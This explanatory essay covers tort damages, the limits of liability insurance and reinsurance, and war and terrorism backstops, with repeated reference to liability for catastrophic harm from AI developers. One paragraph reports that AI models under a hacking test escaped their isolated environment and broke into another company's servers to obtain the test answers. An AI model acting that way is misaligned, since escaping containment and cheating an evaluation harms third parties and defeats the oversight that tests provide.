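# Uninsurable risks and the limits of compensatory damages for catastrophic harm

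## What do damages and liability insurance do?

Compensatory damages are money that a court orders a wrongdoer to pay to make up for a victim's loss. Businesses protect themselves against such orders by paying premiums for liability insurance, and if they harm somebody, the insurer pays the victim. This works reasonably well for car crashes and faulty toasters. It can fail for harm on the scale of a wrecked national power grid, where damages could exceed both what any insurer would agree to cover and what the responsible company owns. An uninsurable risk is a risk of harm so large that nobody could enforce an award of full compensation for it.

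Tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract, governs these awards. The victim brings a tort case, rather than the state as in a criminal case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law*, the usual remedy is an order to pay damages. American tort law is mostly state law, and judges developed much of it case by case before legislatures began to intervene.

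Compensation is easy to calculate when the loss has a market price. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of a defendant who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to somebody's property and may owe the owner $3,000. Juries also put a figure on pain, which has no market price. In theory, the payment should leave the victim indifferent between suffering the injury with the money and never suffering it. In exceptional cases, where the defendant behaved especially badly, a court may add punitive damages to punish or deter.

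Compensatory damages also deter carelessness. Suppose a chemical plant has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an explosion that would cost its neighbours $40 million. The average cost to them is $40,000 a year. A safety system that removed the danger for $10,000 a year would benefit the town as a whole, but an owner who never had to pay the neighbours would save $10,000 a year by leaving it out. Economists call the neighbours' risk an externality, which is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, so the buyer and seller don't have to count it. Liability makes the owner count the $40,000 when deciding whether to install the safety system.

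*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) describes the risks of advanced AI in the same way. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objects that companies train and release AI systems while other people bear much of the danger. He would tax carbon emissions, because it is easy to measure a tonne of carbon dioxide but hard to link it to a particular storm. He expects harm from AI to be easier to trace to a particular system and its developer, which makes lawsuits a more natural tool than a tax.

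How much tort law deters in practice is less certain. CALI's *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law* acknowledges that scholars dispute the size of the effect and find it difficult to measure. Almost every large organisation accepts some liability as a cost of doing business. This is compatible with deterrence, since a firm that budgets for accidents will still pay for prevention wherever it costs less than the liability. But deterrence depends on firms making that comparison and getting it roughly right.

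Whether a defendant owes anything depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, the victim must show that the defendant had a duty to take reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused, directly enough, an injury that courts recognise. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm however careful it was. Courts apply strict liability to sellers of defective products and to activities they class as abnormally dangerous. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off your hand. The neighbour owes you compensation even if he took reasonable precautions.

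Besides the victim's burden of proof, the choice between negligence and strict liability affects how much risky activity people undertake. Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles put pedestrians at extra risk, but few judges would let a jury find him negligent for the detour itself. Strict liability would make him weigh the view against the added danger. Ramakrishnan still prefers negligence for AI developers, partly because AI also benefits outsiders in ways that earn the developer nothing, so making developers pay for every harm while ignoring those benefits could discourage useful work.

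Neither rule puts any money into the defendant's account, however, and a victim who has won in court still has to collect.

### From judgment to payment

The insurer normally pays first, covering what its policyholder owes to others up to a policy limit, which is a maximum sum for each accident or each year. A large company may stack several policies from different insurers, so that one begins to pay when another reaches its limit.

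Insurance can weaken deterrence, because a company whose insurer will pay has less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) lists the usual ways insurers counter it: inspections, safety standards as a condition of cover, and premiums that rise with the risk. Where these work, the owner of the chemical plant pays a higher premium every year that a safety system is missing, even if no explosion occurs.

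Policies also contain exclusions, which list kinds of harm the insurer will not pay for, however small the loss. One common exclusion applies to injury that the policyholder "expected or intended". Insurers have raised doubts about how this wording applies when an AI system causes harm on its own, though the National Law Review's *Rogue AI* suggests that the ordinary rules for reading insurance contracts favour the policyholder. Exclusions written specifically for AI leave less room for dispute. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. A company can therefore lack cover for even a modest loss.

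Insurers often buy insurance of their own from reinsurers. The insurer gives the reinsurer part of the premium, and the reinsurer bears part of the loss, which lets the insurer sell higher limits than it could safely carry alone. The victim usually has no dealings with the reinsurer, since the original insurer still owes the full amount up to the policy limit. Reinsurers can also run short of capital, and Reti and Weil expect that an AI catastrophe could exceed the capital of any single insurer and strain the reinsurance sector.

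Once the insurer has paid up to the limit, the company must pay the rest from its own assets. Suppose the company that owns the chemical plant has $120 million of assets and owes a bank $30 million, with the plant as security, which leaves $90 million. It carries $10 million of liability insurance, the most any insurer will sell it. For simplicity, assume that it has no other debts and that its assets keep their value after the accident.

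| Award to the neighbours | Insurer pays | Company pays | Neighbours go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | $8 million | nothing | nothing |
| $40 million | $10 million | $30 million | nothing |
| $400 million | $10 million | $90 million | $300 million |

If the award is $40 million, the company has to sell assets or borrow to find $30 million, but the neighbours are paid in full. An award of $400 million ends in bankruptcy, the court procedure that gathers an insolvent debtor's assets and divides them among its creditors. A lender with security over particular property is generally paid first from that property. Accident victims are usually ordinary creditors, who share what remains in proportion to their claims. Here the bank recovers its $30 million and the neighbours get the other $90 million. With the insurer's $10 million, they receive $100 million, or 25 cents for each dollar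 of the award. In a real bankruptcy they would probably receive less, because lawyers, administrators and unpaid suppliers would also take a share.

The company's shareholders lose the value of their shares but usually nothing more. Under limited liability, the company alone owes its debts, so its creditors cannot pursue the owners' houses and savings. Courts make narrow exceptions, for example where the owners used the company as a sham. The same rule usually protects a rich parent company from the debts of a poor subsidiary, because the parent is legally a shareholder. The amount a victim can recover may therefore depend on which company in the group is liable.

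### Three limits that are easy to confuse

The insurer's ceiling, $10 million in the example, is the most that an insurer, or the whole market, will agree to pay for one policyholder or event. A policy limit may be lower, since a company can choose to buy less cover than insurers would sell it.

The collectible amount, W, is what victims could obtain from the defendant, namely its insurance plus the assets that survive the event. For the chemical company, W is $100 million. A defendant is judgment-proof if its W is smaller than the damages it would owe, so even a company worth billions is judgment-proof against a large enough claim.

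An explosion that costs $40 million is four times the insurer's ceiling, yet the neighbours still recover in full. Harm above the ceiling can be compensated if the defendant has enough wealth of its own. With $5 billion of free assets and the same small policy, the company could pay the $400 million award as well. But if the explosion destroys the plant and the customers leave, W shrinks at the moment when the victims need it.

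The remaining limit is that the law gives no claim for some real losses. Suppose the explosion also closes the only road into town for a month, and shops that suffered no physical damage lose $25 million in sales. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts are generally reluctant to hear negligence claims for lost revenue alone, so the shops may well get nothing, even from the company with $5 billion. Weil calls a loss of this sort a legally noncompensable harm. His examples include election interference using AI, and a company publishing its model, which helps rivals catch up and pushes one of them to rush out something dangerous. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 interview, Weil also points out that American damages for a death leave out what the victim's life was worth to the victim. Legislators and judges can widen the right to sue, but that does little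 for victims once the defendant has run out of money.

An AI company's insurance limit can be far below what the company could pay itself. The reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million, the Hindustan Times reports. A $60 million loss would exceed that limit, but the same article describes the biggest AI developers as rich enough to cover many liabilities themselves, short of a major incident. In the 2024 interview, Weil said he understood the top of the insurance market to be around $10 billion. His own paper had used a threshold of $1 trillion, and he called the true figure an open question.

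Weil gives two tests for whether a risk is "uninsurable". In his 2024 essay on AI governance, a risk is uninsurable if nobody could enforce the damages award, either because paying it would bankrupt the defendant or because the disaster has left no working courts. In the interview he suggests a more practical cutoff, the largest policy that a developer can show it is able to buy. The two tests give nearly the same answer for a developer with little wealth of its own, but not for a rich one. The chemical company's $40 million explosion would count as uninsurable under the policy cutoff, even though the victims could collect the full amount. Enforceability is the better test for deterrence, because a company that must pay $30 million of its own money has at least as much reason to be careful as one whose insurer pays.

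Since at least the 1980s, economists have studied defendants who cannot pay the damages they owe. Weil gave the argument about such defendants its current form in AI governance, starting with *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil argues there that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. No developer could pay the full cost of such a catastrophe, so the prospect of compensatory damages gives developers too little reason to prevent one.

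In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, to find the answers to the test. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil classes the damage as the kind that a court could make OpenAI pay for. If the models had attacked critical infrastructure instead, the harm could have exceeded anything the developer was able to pay, and he argues that the threat of liability stops deterring at that point. He proposes using punitive damages in smaller cases to charge developers for the larger danger. Ramakrishnan disagrees with him about strict liability but accepts that full compensation would bankrupt even the richest developers in some of the scenarios that worry them both.

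## Why is there a limit to what insurers will cover?

An insurer can promise far more money than it has because most of its customers won't need it in the same year. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that American property and casualty insurers, which cover buildings, cars and liability, have sold $30 trillion to $45 trillion of cover. Their combined surplus, meaning their assets minus their liabilities, is about $1.1 trillion. They can pay as long as only a small share of the claims arrive together. Insurers limit what they cover largely because some claims would arrive together, and because a single claim could be too large to pay.

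Economists who call such a risk uninsurable usually mean only that insurers decline to cover it, not that nobody could enforce the damages award.

### What makes a risk insurable?

Baruch Berliner's *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982) lists nine criteria for deciding whether an insurer can take on a risk, and later studies still use his list. Fires in ordinary houses are easy to insure against. An insurer covering 100,000 similar houses can't tell which ones will burn this year, but it can predict the number quite well, since a kitchen fire in one town doesn't affect the chance of one in another. Such predictions require many similar policies and independent losses, meaning that one customer's claim doesn't make another's more likely.

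The insurer has to estimate the average loss too. Decades of records make this easy for fire. Without records, insurers rely on engineering or experts' guesses, and they charge extra for the uncertainty. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) connects the extra charge to the winner's curse. If ten insurers bid for an unfamiliar risk, the lowest bid tends to come from the insurer that underestimated the risk most, so a sensible bidder raises its first estimate.

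The most an insurer can lose on a house is roughly the cost of rebuilding it and replacing the contents. Liability has no such maximum, because a company can injure any number of people, so the insurer has to set one by writing a limit into the policy. Cutler and Zeckhauser (1999), in *Reinsurance for Catastrophes and Cataclysms*, describe insurers as so averse to open-ended risks that the premium they would need to cover one is prohibitive.

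The customer's own conduct can also limit what insurers will cover. This problem, called moral hazard, is fairly mild in fire insurance, since homeowners have other reasons to avoid a fire. It is milder still for natural disasters. Froot (1999), in *Introduction to "The Financing of Catastrophe Risk"*, observes that nobody can cause an earthquake, whereas a company can influence its own liability. Adverse selection is a related problem, which NAMIC, an association of American insurers, counts among the reasons private markets struggle with extreme risks. Customers who know they are in danger are the keenest to buy insurance. Their claims push up the premium, which drives safer customers away.

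The premium must also be one that customers will pay. It has to cover the average claim, the insurer's running costs and a return for the investors whose money is held in reserve for a bad year. If the total is more than the cover is worth to customers, they won't buy it. Failing one of the other conditions often raises the premium, and the increase can be extremely large when claims are not independent of one another.

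### A thousand policies, separately and together

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10 million claim. Claims would average $100,000 per policy per year, so total premiums of $100 million would cover an average year, ignoring running costs.

If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, with a standard deviation of about three (the square root of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99). It will get more than 21 claims in fewer than one year in a thousand. To survive all but those years, the insurer must be able to pay $210 million. Premiums bring in $100 million, so investors must supply the other $110 million.

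Now suppose a single event, with a 1% chance each year, triggers all 1,000 claims at once. Claims still average $100 million a year. But in one year out of a hundred the insurer owes $10 billion, and to survive that year it needs $9.9 billion of capital, ninety times as much as before.

Investors charge for having their money tied up this way. The table assumes they want 5% a year on top of what they could earn from safe bonds.

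| | Independent losses | All policies fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Claims the insurer must be able to pay | $210 million | $10 billion |
| Capital needed besides premiums | $110 million | $9.9 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $5.5 million | $495 million |
| Premium per policy | $105,500 | $595,000 |

The 5% rate is only an illustration, but the gap would be wide at any plausible rate. Customers whose losses occur together pay almost six dollars for each dollar of average loss. Selling more policies doesn't lower that price. Quadrupling the number of policies halves the variation relative to the average if losses are independent, but if they occur together, it only quadruples the amount the insurer must pay at once.

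Most real risks fall somewhere in between. Cutler and Zeckhauser point out that a Florida insurer cannot spread its hurricane risk by insuring more Florida houses, but it can swap some of that risk for a Californian insurer's earthquake risk, and reinsurance makes such swaps possible. Car insurers need reinsurance less because their losses come from thousands of unconnected crashes. In 1995, they passed less than 10% of their premiums to outside reinsurers.

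Losses on liability policies can be correlated even when the accidents are independent. If courts begin to award more for a type of injury, every policy covering that injury becomes more expensive to honour, including those already sold. Cutler and Zeckhauser count such a shift as a possible "cataclysm", their word for an event that strains the reserves of the world's insurers and reinsurers.

An insurer whose policyholders all claim at once could try to save premiums in advance to cover the losses. After ten years without a disaster, it would have about $1 billion, a tenth of what it would owe, and the disaster might come in year two. Jaffee and Russell (1997), in *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets and Uninsurable Risks*, argue that American institutions made such saving difficult. Accounting rules prevented insurers from setting aside reserves for disasters that had not yet happened,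 and tax law gave them no incentive to do so. Managers also feared that holding large liquid assets would attract a takeover. In their view, this inability to arrange enough capital explains the failure of private catastrophe insurance better than moral hazard or adverse selection does.

### How much could the industry pay?

Desjardins and Dionne (2025), in *A re-examination of the US insurance market capacity to pay catastrophe losses*, put the capital of American property and liability insurers at $1.23 trillion in 2023, a little above Trout's figure. Claims and the cost of handling them came to $633 billion that year, about half as much. The capital already backs every policy these insurers have sold, including those for car crashes, warehouse fires and workplace injuries. If they spent all of it on one disaster, they could not safely honour their other policies. They would have to raise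 new capital quickly, and NAMIC notes that a huge loss can disrupt the financial markets where they would try to raise it.

The money is also divided among 1,753 companies, each of which owes only what its own policies promise. One company held $226 billion of it, or 18%. If a hurricane mainly strikes a small insurer's customers, that insurer can fail while the other insurers' capital goes unused. Cummins, Doherty and Lo (2002), in *Can insurers pay for the "big one"?*, therefore define the industry's capacity as the amount it could pay after a loss of a given size. They show that capacity is greatest when each insurer's losses, after reinsurance, are perfectly correlated with those of the whole industry.

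Desjardins and Dionne use this definition to estimate how much of a catastrophe the insurers could pay on top of their ordinary claims. With the capital they had in 2023, they could have paid 98.2% of a $200 billion catastrophe and 86.5% of a $600 billion one. In 1997, they could have paid only 81.3% of a $200 billion catastrophe.

These estimates describe a loss spread over many policies, such as a storm that damages a million homes. But when a court judgment is against one company, only the insurers that sold policies to that company owe anything, and only up to those policies' limits. The industry could have hundreds of billions of dollars to spare and still owe the victims of the chemical explosion only $10 million.

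Trout finds that the largest single policies, for airlines and operators of nuclear plants, cover up to a few billion dollars. Some companies stack several such policies, and he is confident that no company's combined cover exceeds $20 billion. That ceiling is twice the figure Weil gave in his 2024 interview, and less than 2% of the industry's surplus. However, Trout infers it from the cover companies have bought, which depends on demand as well as supply. According to Froot, some companies buy too little insurance because they assume that somebody will rescue them after a disaster.

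Froot's evidence from the 1990s suggests that supply was also a constraint. Insurers that bought reinsurance had passed on less than 30% of their exposure to an event costing the industry about $5 billion, and hardly any of the losses above that. The world's reinsurers together had roughly $57 billion of capital. American insurers have more than tripled their capital since 1997, so these figures are a poor guide to present limits, but they show how cover shrinks for the most dangerous losses.

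The price of this cover puzzled Froot. Earthquakes and hurricanes have little to do with the stock market, so an investor with a varied portfolio can take on a little catastrophe risk without making the portfolio much riskier, and ought to accept a premium close to the average loss. But when the California Earthquake Authority bought $1.05 billion of cover from a subsidiary of Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, it agreed to pay an average of 10.75% of that sum per year. The chance of a payout was 1.7% per year, so the price was more than six times the average loss. On the day of the announcement, Berkshire's market value rose by over $400 million more than the market's overall gain would explain.

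One of Froot's explanations is a shortage of capital, and price movements give it some support. Reinsurance became much more expensive after Hurricane Andrew depleted insurers' capital in 1992, then became cheaper over the next few years. Insurers may also have concluded from the hurricane that they had been underestimating the danger, in which case part of the increase corrected an earlier mistake.

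Insurers can also leave a risk uncovered when they collectively have enough capital to cover it. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, model insurers that have limited liability and face heavy-tailed losses, where extreme outcomes are far more likely than under a bell curve. Two insurers that swap half their policies both become safer if the risks are ordinary, but with heavy-tailed risks the swap may only give each of them a second possible cause of bankruptcy. Spreading the risk may be worthwhile only when many insurers do it together, so no insurer gains by going first. They therefore stay out of a market they could supply collectively, though a central agency might be able to coordinate their entry.

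Customers can contribute to the failure too. *Catastrophe insurance equilibrium with correlated claims* (2015) shows that when prices are low, raising them can attract more customers if those customers know they will all claim at once. One explanation is that a very cheap policy is worth little if the insurer will run out of money before customers need it.

### Have insurers priced new catastrophes well?

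An insurer with plenty of capital still has to decide what to charge. In an appendix to his 2025 paper, Trout reviews how insurers priced four kinds of catastrophe: cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. Much of his evidence concerns the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. Insurers typically aim for a ratio of 40% to 60%, and one above 90% suggests they charged too little or had an unexpectedly bad year.

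Cyber insurance did well by this measure. The NotPetya attack of 2017 caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet the loss ratio for cyber insurance that year was only 32.4%. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to criminals exploiting the sudden move to working from home during the pandemic. It later returned to its earlier level.

Life insurers had built epidemics into their models and came through the pandemic fairly well. Insurers that cover businesses for lost trade had not foreseen long lockdowns. Some believed their policies excluded pandemics but lost in court because the wording was unclear.

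Insurers' record on nuclear risk is more impressive, because they had very few accidents to learn from. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The American government's main study at the time had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate.

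Before September 2001, insurers commonly covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks that month cost them $32.5 billion, and many then stopped covering terrorism.

Trout concludes that insurers price a danger competently once they have recognised it, even if they are unsure how likely it is, but fail badly with dangers they had not thought of. He adds that governments and financial markets missed the same dangers. Severe AI accidents are at least a recognised possibility, which is mildly encouraging for efforts to insure them.

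Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and his reading of the record is rather generous. As he acknowledges, cyber policies contain extensive exclusions and lower limits for catastrophic scenarios. Nuclear insurers have barely raised their maximum cover since 1957, after inflation. The record therefore mostly concerns the part of each risk that insurers chose to cover. Two American estimates from 2023 suggest how large the uninsured part might be. One is that insurers would lose $30 billion in a one-in-250-year cyber catastrophe, and the other is that a severe attack would cost the whole economy $1.1 trillion over five years. The estimates are for different attacks, and the second includes slower growth that no policy would cover, but the insured share would probably be small.

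Loss ratios are also a weak test of how well an insurer has priced a rare disaster. The insurer whose 1,000 policies all produce claims at once would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100, and would look very well managed until the year it owed $10 billion. The nuclear comparison is better evidence because it checks the insurers' probability against what later happened, but serious reactor accidents are so rare that this check also rests on little data.

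### Is "uninsurable" just another word for expensive?

One possible objection is that most of this describes a high price rather than a limit. Berkshire Hathaway was willing to cover a Californian earthquake once the premium reached six times the average loss, and other cover that seems unavailable might be offered on similar terms. Cutler and Zeckhauser give two reasons why insurers facing a new danger often withdraw instead of charging more. The first is that regulators may not let them raise their rates, which supports the objection because governments could remove that obstacle. The second is that insurers are averse to open-ended losses, which a firm policy limit can reduce.

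Catastrophe bonds let a company buy protection from investors instead of insurers. Investors pay money into a separate account, and the company pays them a return well above that of a safe bond. If a specified disaster happens before the bond matures, such as an earthquake above a certain magnitude in a certain region, the company receives the money and the investors lose it. Otherwise the investors get it back. Because the money is set aside at the start, the cover doesn't depend on an insurer staying solvent.

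The bond requires a dollar of capital for every dollar of cover. That would be very wasteful for house fires, since the pool of 1,000 independent policies needed only $210 million to support $10 billion of cover. But when all the policies face claims at once, an ordinary insurer would also need the full $10 billion, so the bond ties up no more capital than ordinary insurance would.

Catastrophe bonds also draw on a much bigger pool of money than insurance does. In 1999, Cutler and Zeckhauser described $10 billion as large for the insurance market but tiny compared with American capital markets, which they valued at more than $10 trillion. Artemis, a trade publication on catastrophe bonds, recommends them to insurers as protection against unlikely, extreme losses that may be cheap to buy.

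Reti and Weil would extend the idea to AI, with investors taking on part of the risk of an extreme accident. This would be harder than insuring against an earthquake. An AI developer's decisions affect whether an accident happens, so moral hazard is a problem again. Investors would need a definition of the triggering event that was as easy to verify as an earthquake's magnitude. The same accident might also hurt their other investments. If it shut down a national power grid, for example, almost every company in the country would suffer. Investors would then have no reason to accept the low return that Froot thought fair for hurricanes.

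Insurers can also form a pool, in which each takes a share of the same risk. Nuclear insurers do this, and Trout (2024) expects that insurers would almost certainly have to do it for catastrophic AI risks. A pool could help with the trap that Ibragimov and colleagues describe, because its members enter the market together. But it can only pay out what its members put in, and their capital already backs other policies.

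The sceptic is probably right that Trout's maximum of $20 billion is not a natural limit. Money and organisation might raise it to $100 billion for one company, which would still use less than a tenth of the American industry's surplus. If investors again wanted 5% above the return on safe bonds, the capital would cost roughly $5 billion a year before counting any expected losses, and a very large company might pay that.

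Cover of $1 trillion, the threshold in Weil's original paper, would cost $50 billion a year on the same assumption. It would also tie up nearly all of the surplus that backs every other policy in the country, or a comparable sum from outside investors, who would probably want more than 5% for taking on a risk that large. Insurance against a catastrophe that killed everyone would be useless at any premium, and Trout treats such risks as plainly beyond commercial insurance.

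## Why are war and terrorism largely left to governments?

British fire policies had excluded damage by invading armies since the eighteenth century, but owners could buy separate war cover. In 1937, London insurers agreed to stop selling that cover for property on land. The war in Spain was beginning to show that bombers could now destroy thousands of insured buildings in a few nights. From January 1938, insurers at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers share risks, used a standard exclusion for invasion, civil war and hostilities, with or without a declaration of war. Most property policies still contain a similar exclusion.

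Insurers went on covering cargo against war, but only while it was aboard a ship, because they could spread the risk of losses at sea. Ships at sea are far apart, so an enemy usually has to sink them a few at a time. A dockside warehouse might hold the cargo of dozens of ships, and a single raid could burn all of it.

Governments took over war risk on land. Britain's War Damage Act of 1941 set up a commission to pay for bombed buildings, including those hit since the war began. Owners of land and buildings had to contribute according to their property's taxable value. If the scheme had been voluntary, owners near the London docks would have rushed to join, while many in rural Wales would have stayed out. The contributions didn't have to cover the whole cost, because the state could borrow the rest and repay it from taxes over decades.

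The American government created its own insurer, later called the War Damage Corporation, six days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. It covered property free of charge until July 1942, then sold policies through private insurers, which took a small share of the profits and losses. The corporation made money because enemy action barely touched the American mainland, so its profit doesn't show that its premiums were high enough for the risk.

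Moral hazard was a weak objection to these schemes. A factory owner could black out the windows and train a fire crew, but the government decided how many fighter planes to build and whether to go to war. Promising to compensate the owner therefore did little to make bombing more likely.

### Who paid for September 2001?

Ordinary commercial insurance still covered terrorism in 2001, and insurers could not easily use war exclusions to avoid paying for the September 11 attacks. In 1974, a federal appeals court had made insurers pay for a Pan American jet that Palestinian militants hijacked and blew up in 1970. The court held that war, for insurance purposes, had to involve something closer to a government than the hijackers, and al-Qaeda was no more a government than they were.

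The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) puts the insured losses from the September 11 attacks at about $59 billion in 2024 dollars. This is broadly consistent with Trout's figure of $32.5 billion, which is not adjusted for inflation. Reinsurers bore about two-thirds of the losses. They then began to exclude terrorism, which increasingly left the insurers that dealt directly with customers without reinsurance for any future attack. Those insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude terrorism too, and most states had agreed by early 2002.

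They could not do so everywhere. State laws require workers' compensation insurance, which pays employees injured at work, to cover terrorism without a policy limit. An insurer with many customers in one office district had to accept the risk, find another way to control it, or leave the business.

Only about 12% of the insured losses were for liability, according to an industry estimate cited by the Federal Insurance Office. Most of the rest was for policyholders' own losses, such as damaged buildings, lost business and injured employees. But the potential liability was enormous. Victims could argue that the airlines and their security contractors had carelessly let armed men board, and each hijacked plane was covered by only about $1.5 billion of liability insurance.

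Eleven days after the attacks, President Bush signed the Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act, which limited each airline's liability for the attacks to its insurance coverage. Congress soon gave similar protection to the aircraft's manufacturer, the owners of the airports and those with a property interest in the World Trade Center. New York City's limit was its insurance coverage or $350 million, whichever was greater.

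The same Act created the federally funded September 11th Victim Compensation Fund. Families could claim from it without proving negligence, but they generally had to give up their right to sue. Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who ran the fund, based each award on the victim's lost earnings, added a standard sum for suffering, and subtracted life insurance and some other benefits. Before it closed, the fund awarded about $7 billion. Roughly $6 billion went to the families of 2,880 people who died, an average of just over $2 million per death, and the rest went to 2,680 injured people. Congress reopened the fund in 2011, chiefly for people made ill by the dust, and it has since awarded more than $10 billion.

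A small number of families sued instead. In 2003, the trial judge refused to dismiss their claims, ruling that the airlines owed a duty of care to people on the ground as well as to passengers. The judge also ruled that the hijackers' crimes did not automatically excuse a company that might have stopped them. The families eventually settled, so no jury decided whether the airlines had been negligent.

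Congress had in effect limited what claimants could collect from each airline to its insurance coverage. Because the limit came after the attacks, it can't have made anyone careless beforehand, but it may have led other companies to expect similar treatment. Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for firms taking less care because they expect the government to rescue them.

### How does the American terrorism backstop work?

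Developers found it hard to borrow for new buildings that they could not insure against terrorism. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. The act requires insurers that sell the main kinds of commercial property and casualty policy to offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as their other cover, though insurers choose the price and customers may decline. In return, the Treasury promises to reimburse insurers for part of a very large loss.

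The federal terrorism insurance program pays only if the Treasury Secretary certifies an act of terrorism. The act must be violent or dangerous, be intended to coerce American civilians or influence the U.S. government, and cause at least $5 million of losses, generally within the United States. The Secretary can't certify an act committed in the course of a war that Congress has declared, except for workers' compensation. This exclusion is narrower than the usual one in private policies, which also covers undeclared wars, since Congress last declared war in 1942.

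The federal government then pays only if insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million in the year, a threshold known as the trigger. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it earned on eligible policies in the previous year. The Treasury pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that amount, and the insurer pays the rest.

Suppose an attack in 2026 causes $50 billion of insured losses. The Federal Insurance Office reports that participating insurers earned $327 billion of eligible premiums in 2025, so their deductibles total about $65 billion. If the insurers shared the loss in proportion to their premiums, none would reach its deductible and the Treasury would pay nothing.

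An attack on one city would probably fall more heavily on some insurers than on others. The table shows the effect if the affected insurers earned $100 billion or only $20 billion of the premiums, again assuming that they share the loss in proportion to their premiums.

| Premiums of the affected insurers | Their deductibles | Insurers pay | Treasury pays | Treasury later collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
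| $327 billion | $65.4 billion | $50 billion | nothing | nothing |
| $100 billion | $20 billion | $26 billion | $24 billion | $33.6 billion |
| $20 billion | $4 billion | $13.2 billion | $36.8 billion | $51.5 billion |

In the middle row, insurers pay the first $20 billion and a fifth of the remaining $30 billion. The last column shows what the law calls recoupment. If the industry pays less than a set amount ($58.7 billion for 2026), the Treasury must recover 140% of what it spent to cover the shortfall. It does this through surcharges on all eligible commercial policies, including those of customers who had declined terrorism cover.

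For an attack of this size, the government acts mainly as a lender. It gives the affected insurers money quickly, and businesses across the country repay it with a margin. This resembles Britain's compulsory wartime contributions, except that the charge comes after the damage.

Larger attacks would leave taxpayers with more of the cost. If insured losses came to $100 billion and insurers had paid $40 billion, the Treasury would have to recover only the $18.7 billion needed to bring their share up to $58.7 billion, plus the extra 40% on that amount. Recovering the other $41.3 billion the government paid would be optional. This helps explain why GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that changing the $58.7 billion figure would affect federal costs more than changing the deductibles or the 80% share.

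The backstop is capped at $100 billion of insured losses in a year. Above that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, the government pays nothing more and insurers are not responsible for the excess. The Federal Insurance Office cites a modelling firm's estimate that the worst nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack could cost $625 billion, more than four-fifths of which would exceed the cap. Congress would have to decide afterwards whether to help the victims, as it did in 2001.

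Because the Treasury has never had to make a payment, the best evidence on how losses would be distributed comes from exercises. In 2026, the Treasury asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical combined physical and cyber attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia. Their estimates total about $14.6 billion, nearly nine-tenths of it from the cyber part. That is less than a quarter of the industry's combined deductibles, yet the Treasury would pay about $4.8 billion and later recover all of it.

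Captive insurers, which companies set up to insure themselves, would get almost half of their losses back from the Treasury, compared with about a quarter for the other insurers. This is probably because the deductible depends on premiums, so an insurer that collects little in premiums for a lot of coverage reaches the federal money sooner. The exercise left out small insurers and liability claims. The Federal Insurance Office says it is hard to predict what victims would claim from a company over an attack somebody else committed. The same difficulty makes it hard to price liability insurance for AI developers.

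Insurers earned roughly $64 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025, not counting captives. The Treasury's promise to share their losses looks generous, since it charges them nothing in advance. The absence of claims doesn't prove that insurers charged too much, because the premiums also cover the deductibles and the fifth of further losses that they would bear themselves.

The programme expires at the end of 2027, but both chambers of Congress have already voted to extend it to 2034. The House passed its bill by 373 to 15 in June 2026, and the Senate passed its own on 28 September. Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* reports that the House bill would also, from 2029, double the minimum loss for certification to $10 million, and would require public notice when the Treasury starts considering whether to certify an attack. Hemenway (2026), in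 *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, notes that the two bills differ, so the chambers must agree on one version before the extension can become law.

A short lapse in federal support at the end of 2014 suggests what might happen without it. Terrorism exclusions that insurers had already filed with state regulators took effect automatically. *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office, describes terrorism cover as effectively unavailable nationwide during the lapse. Crapo supports renewal and has reason to stress the disruption, which lasted less than two weeks. Still, even after thirteen years without another attack on the scale of September 11, insurers had prepared to withdraw as soon as federal support ended.

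Britain had already set up a different kind of backstop. After an IRA bomb devastated part of the City of London in 1992, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism there too. In 1993 the government and insurers set up Pool Re, a reinsurer owned by its member insurers. Members bear the first part of a loss and pay premiums to Pool Re, which has built up a fund of several billion pounds to pay the next part. The British Treasury guarantees the rest for a fee and expects repayment of anything it advances.

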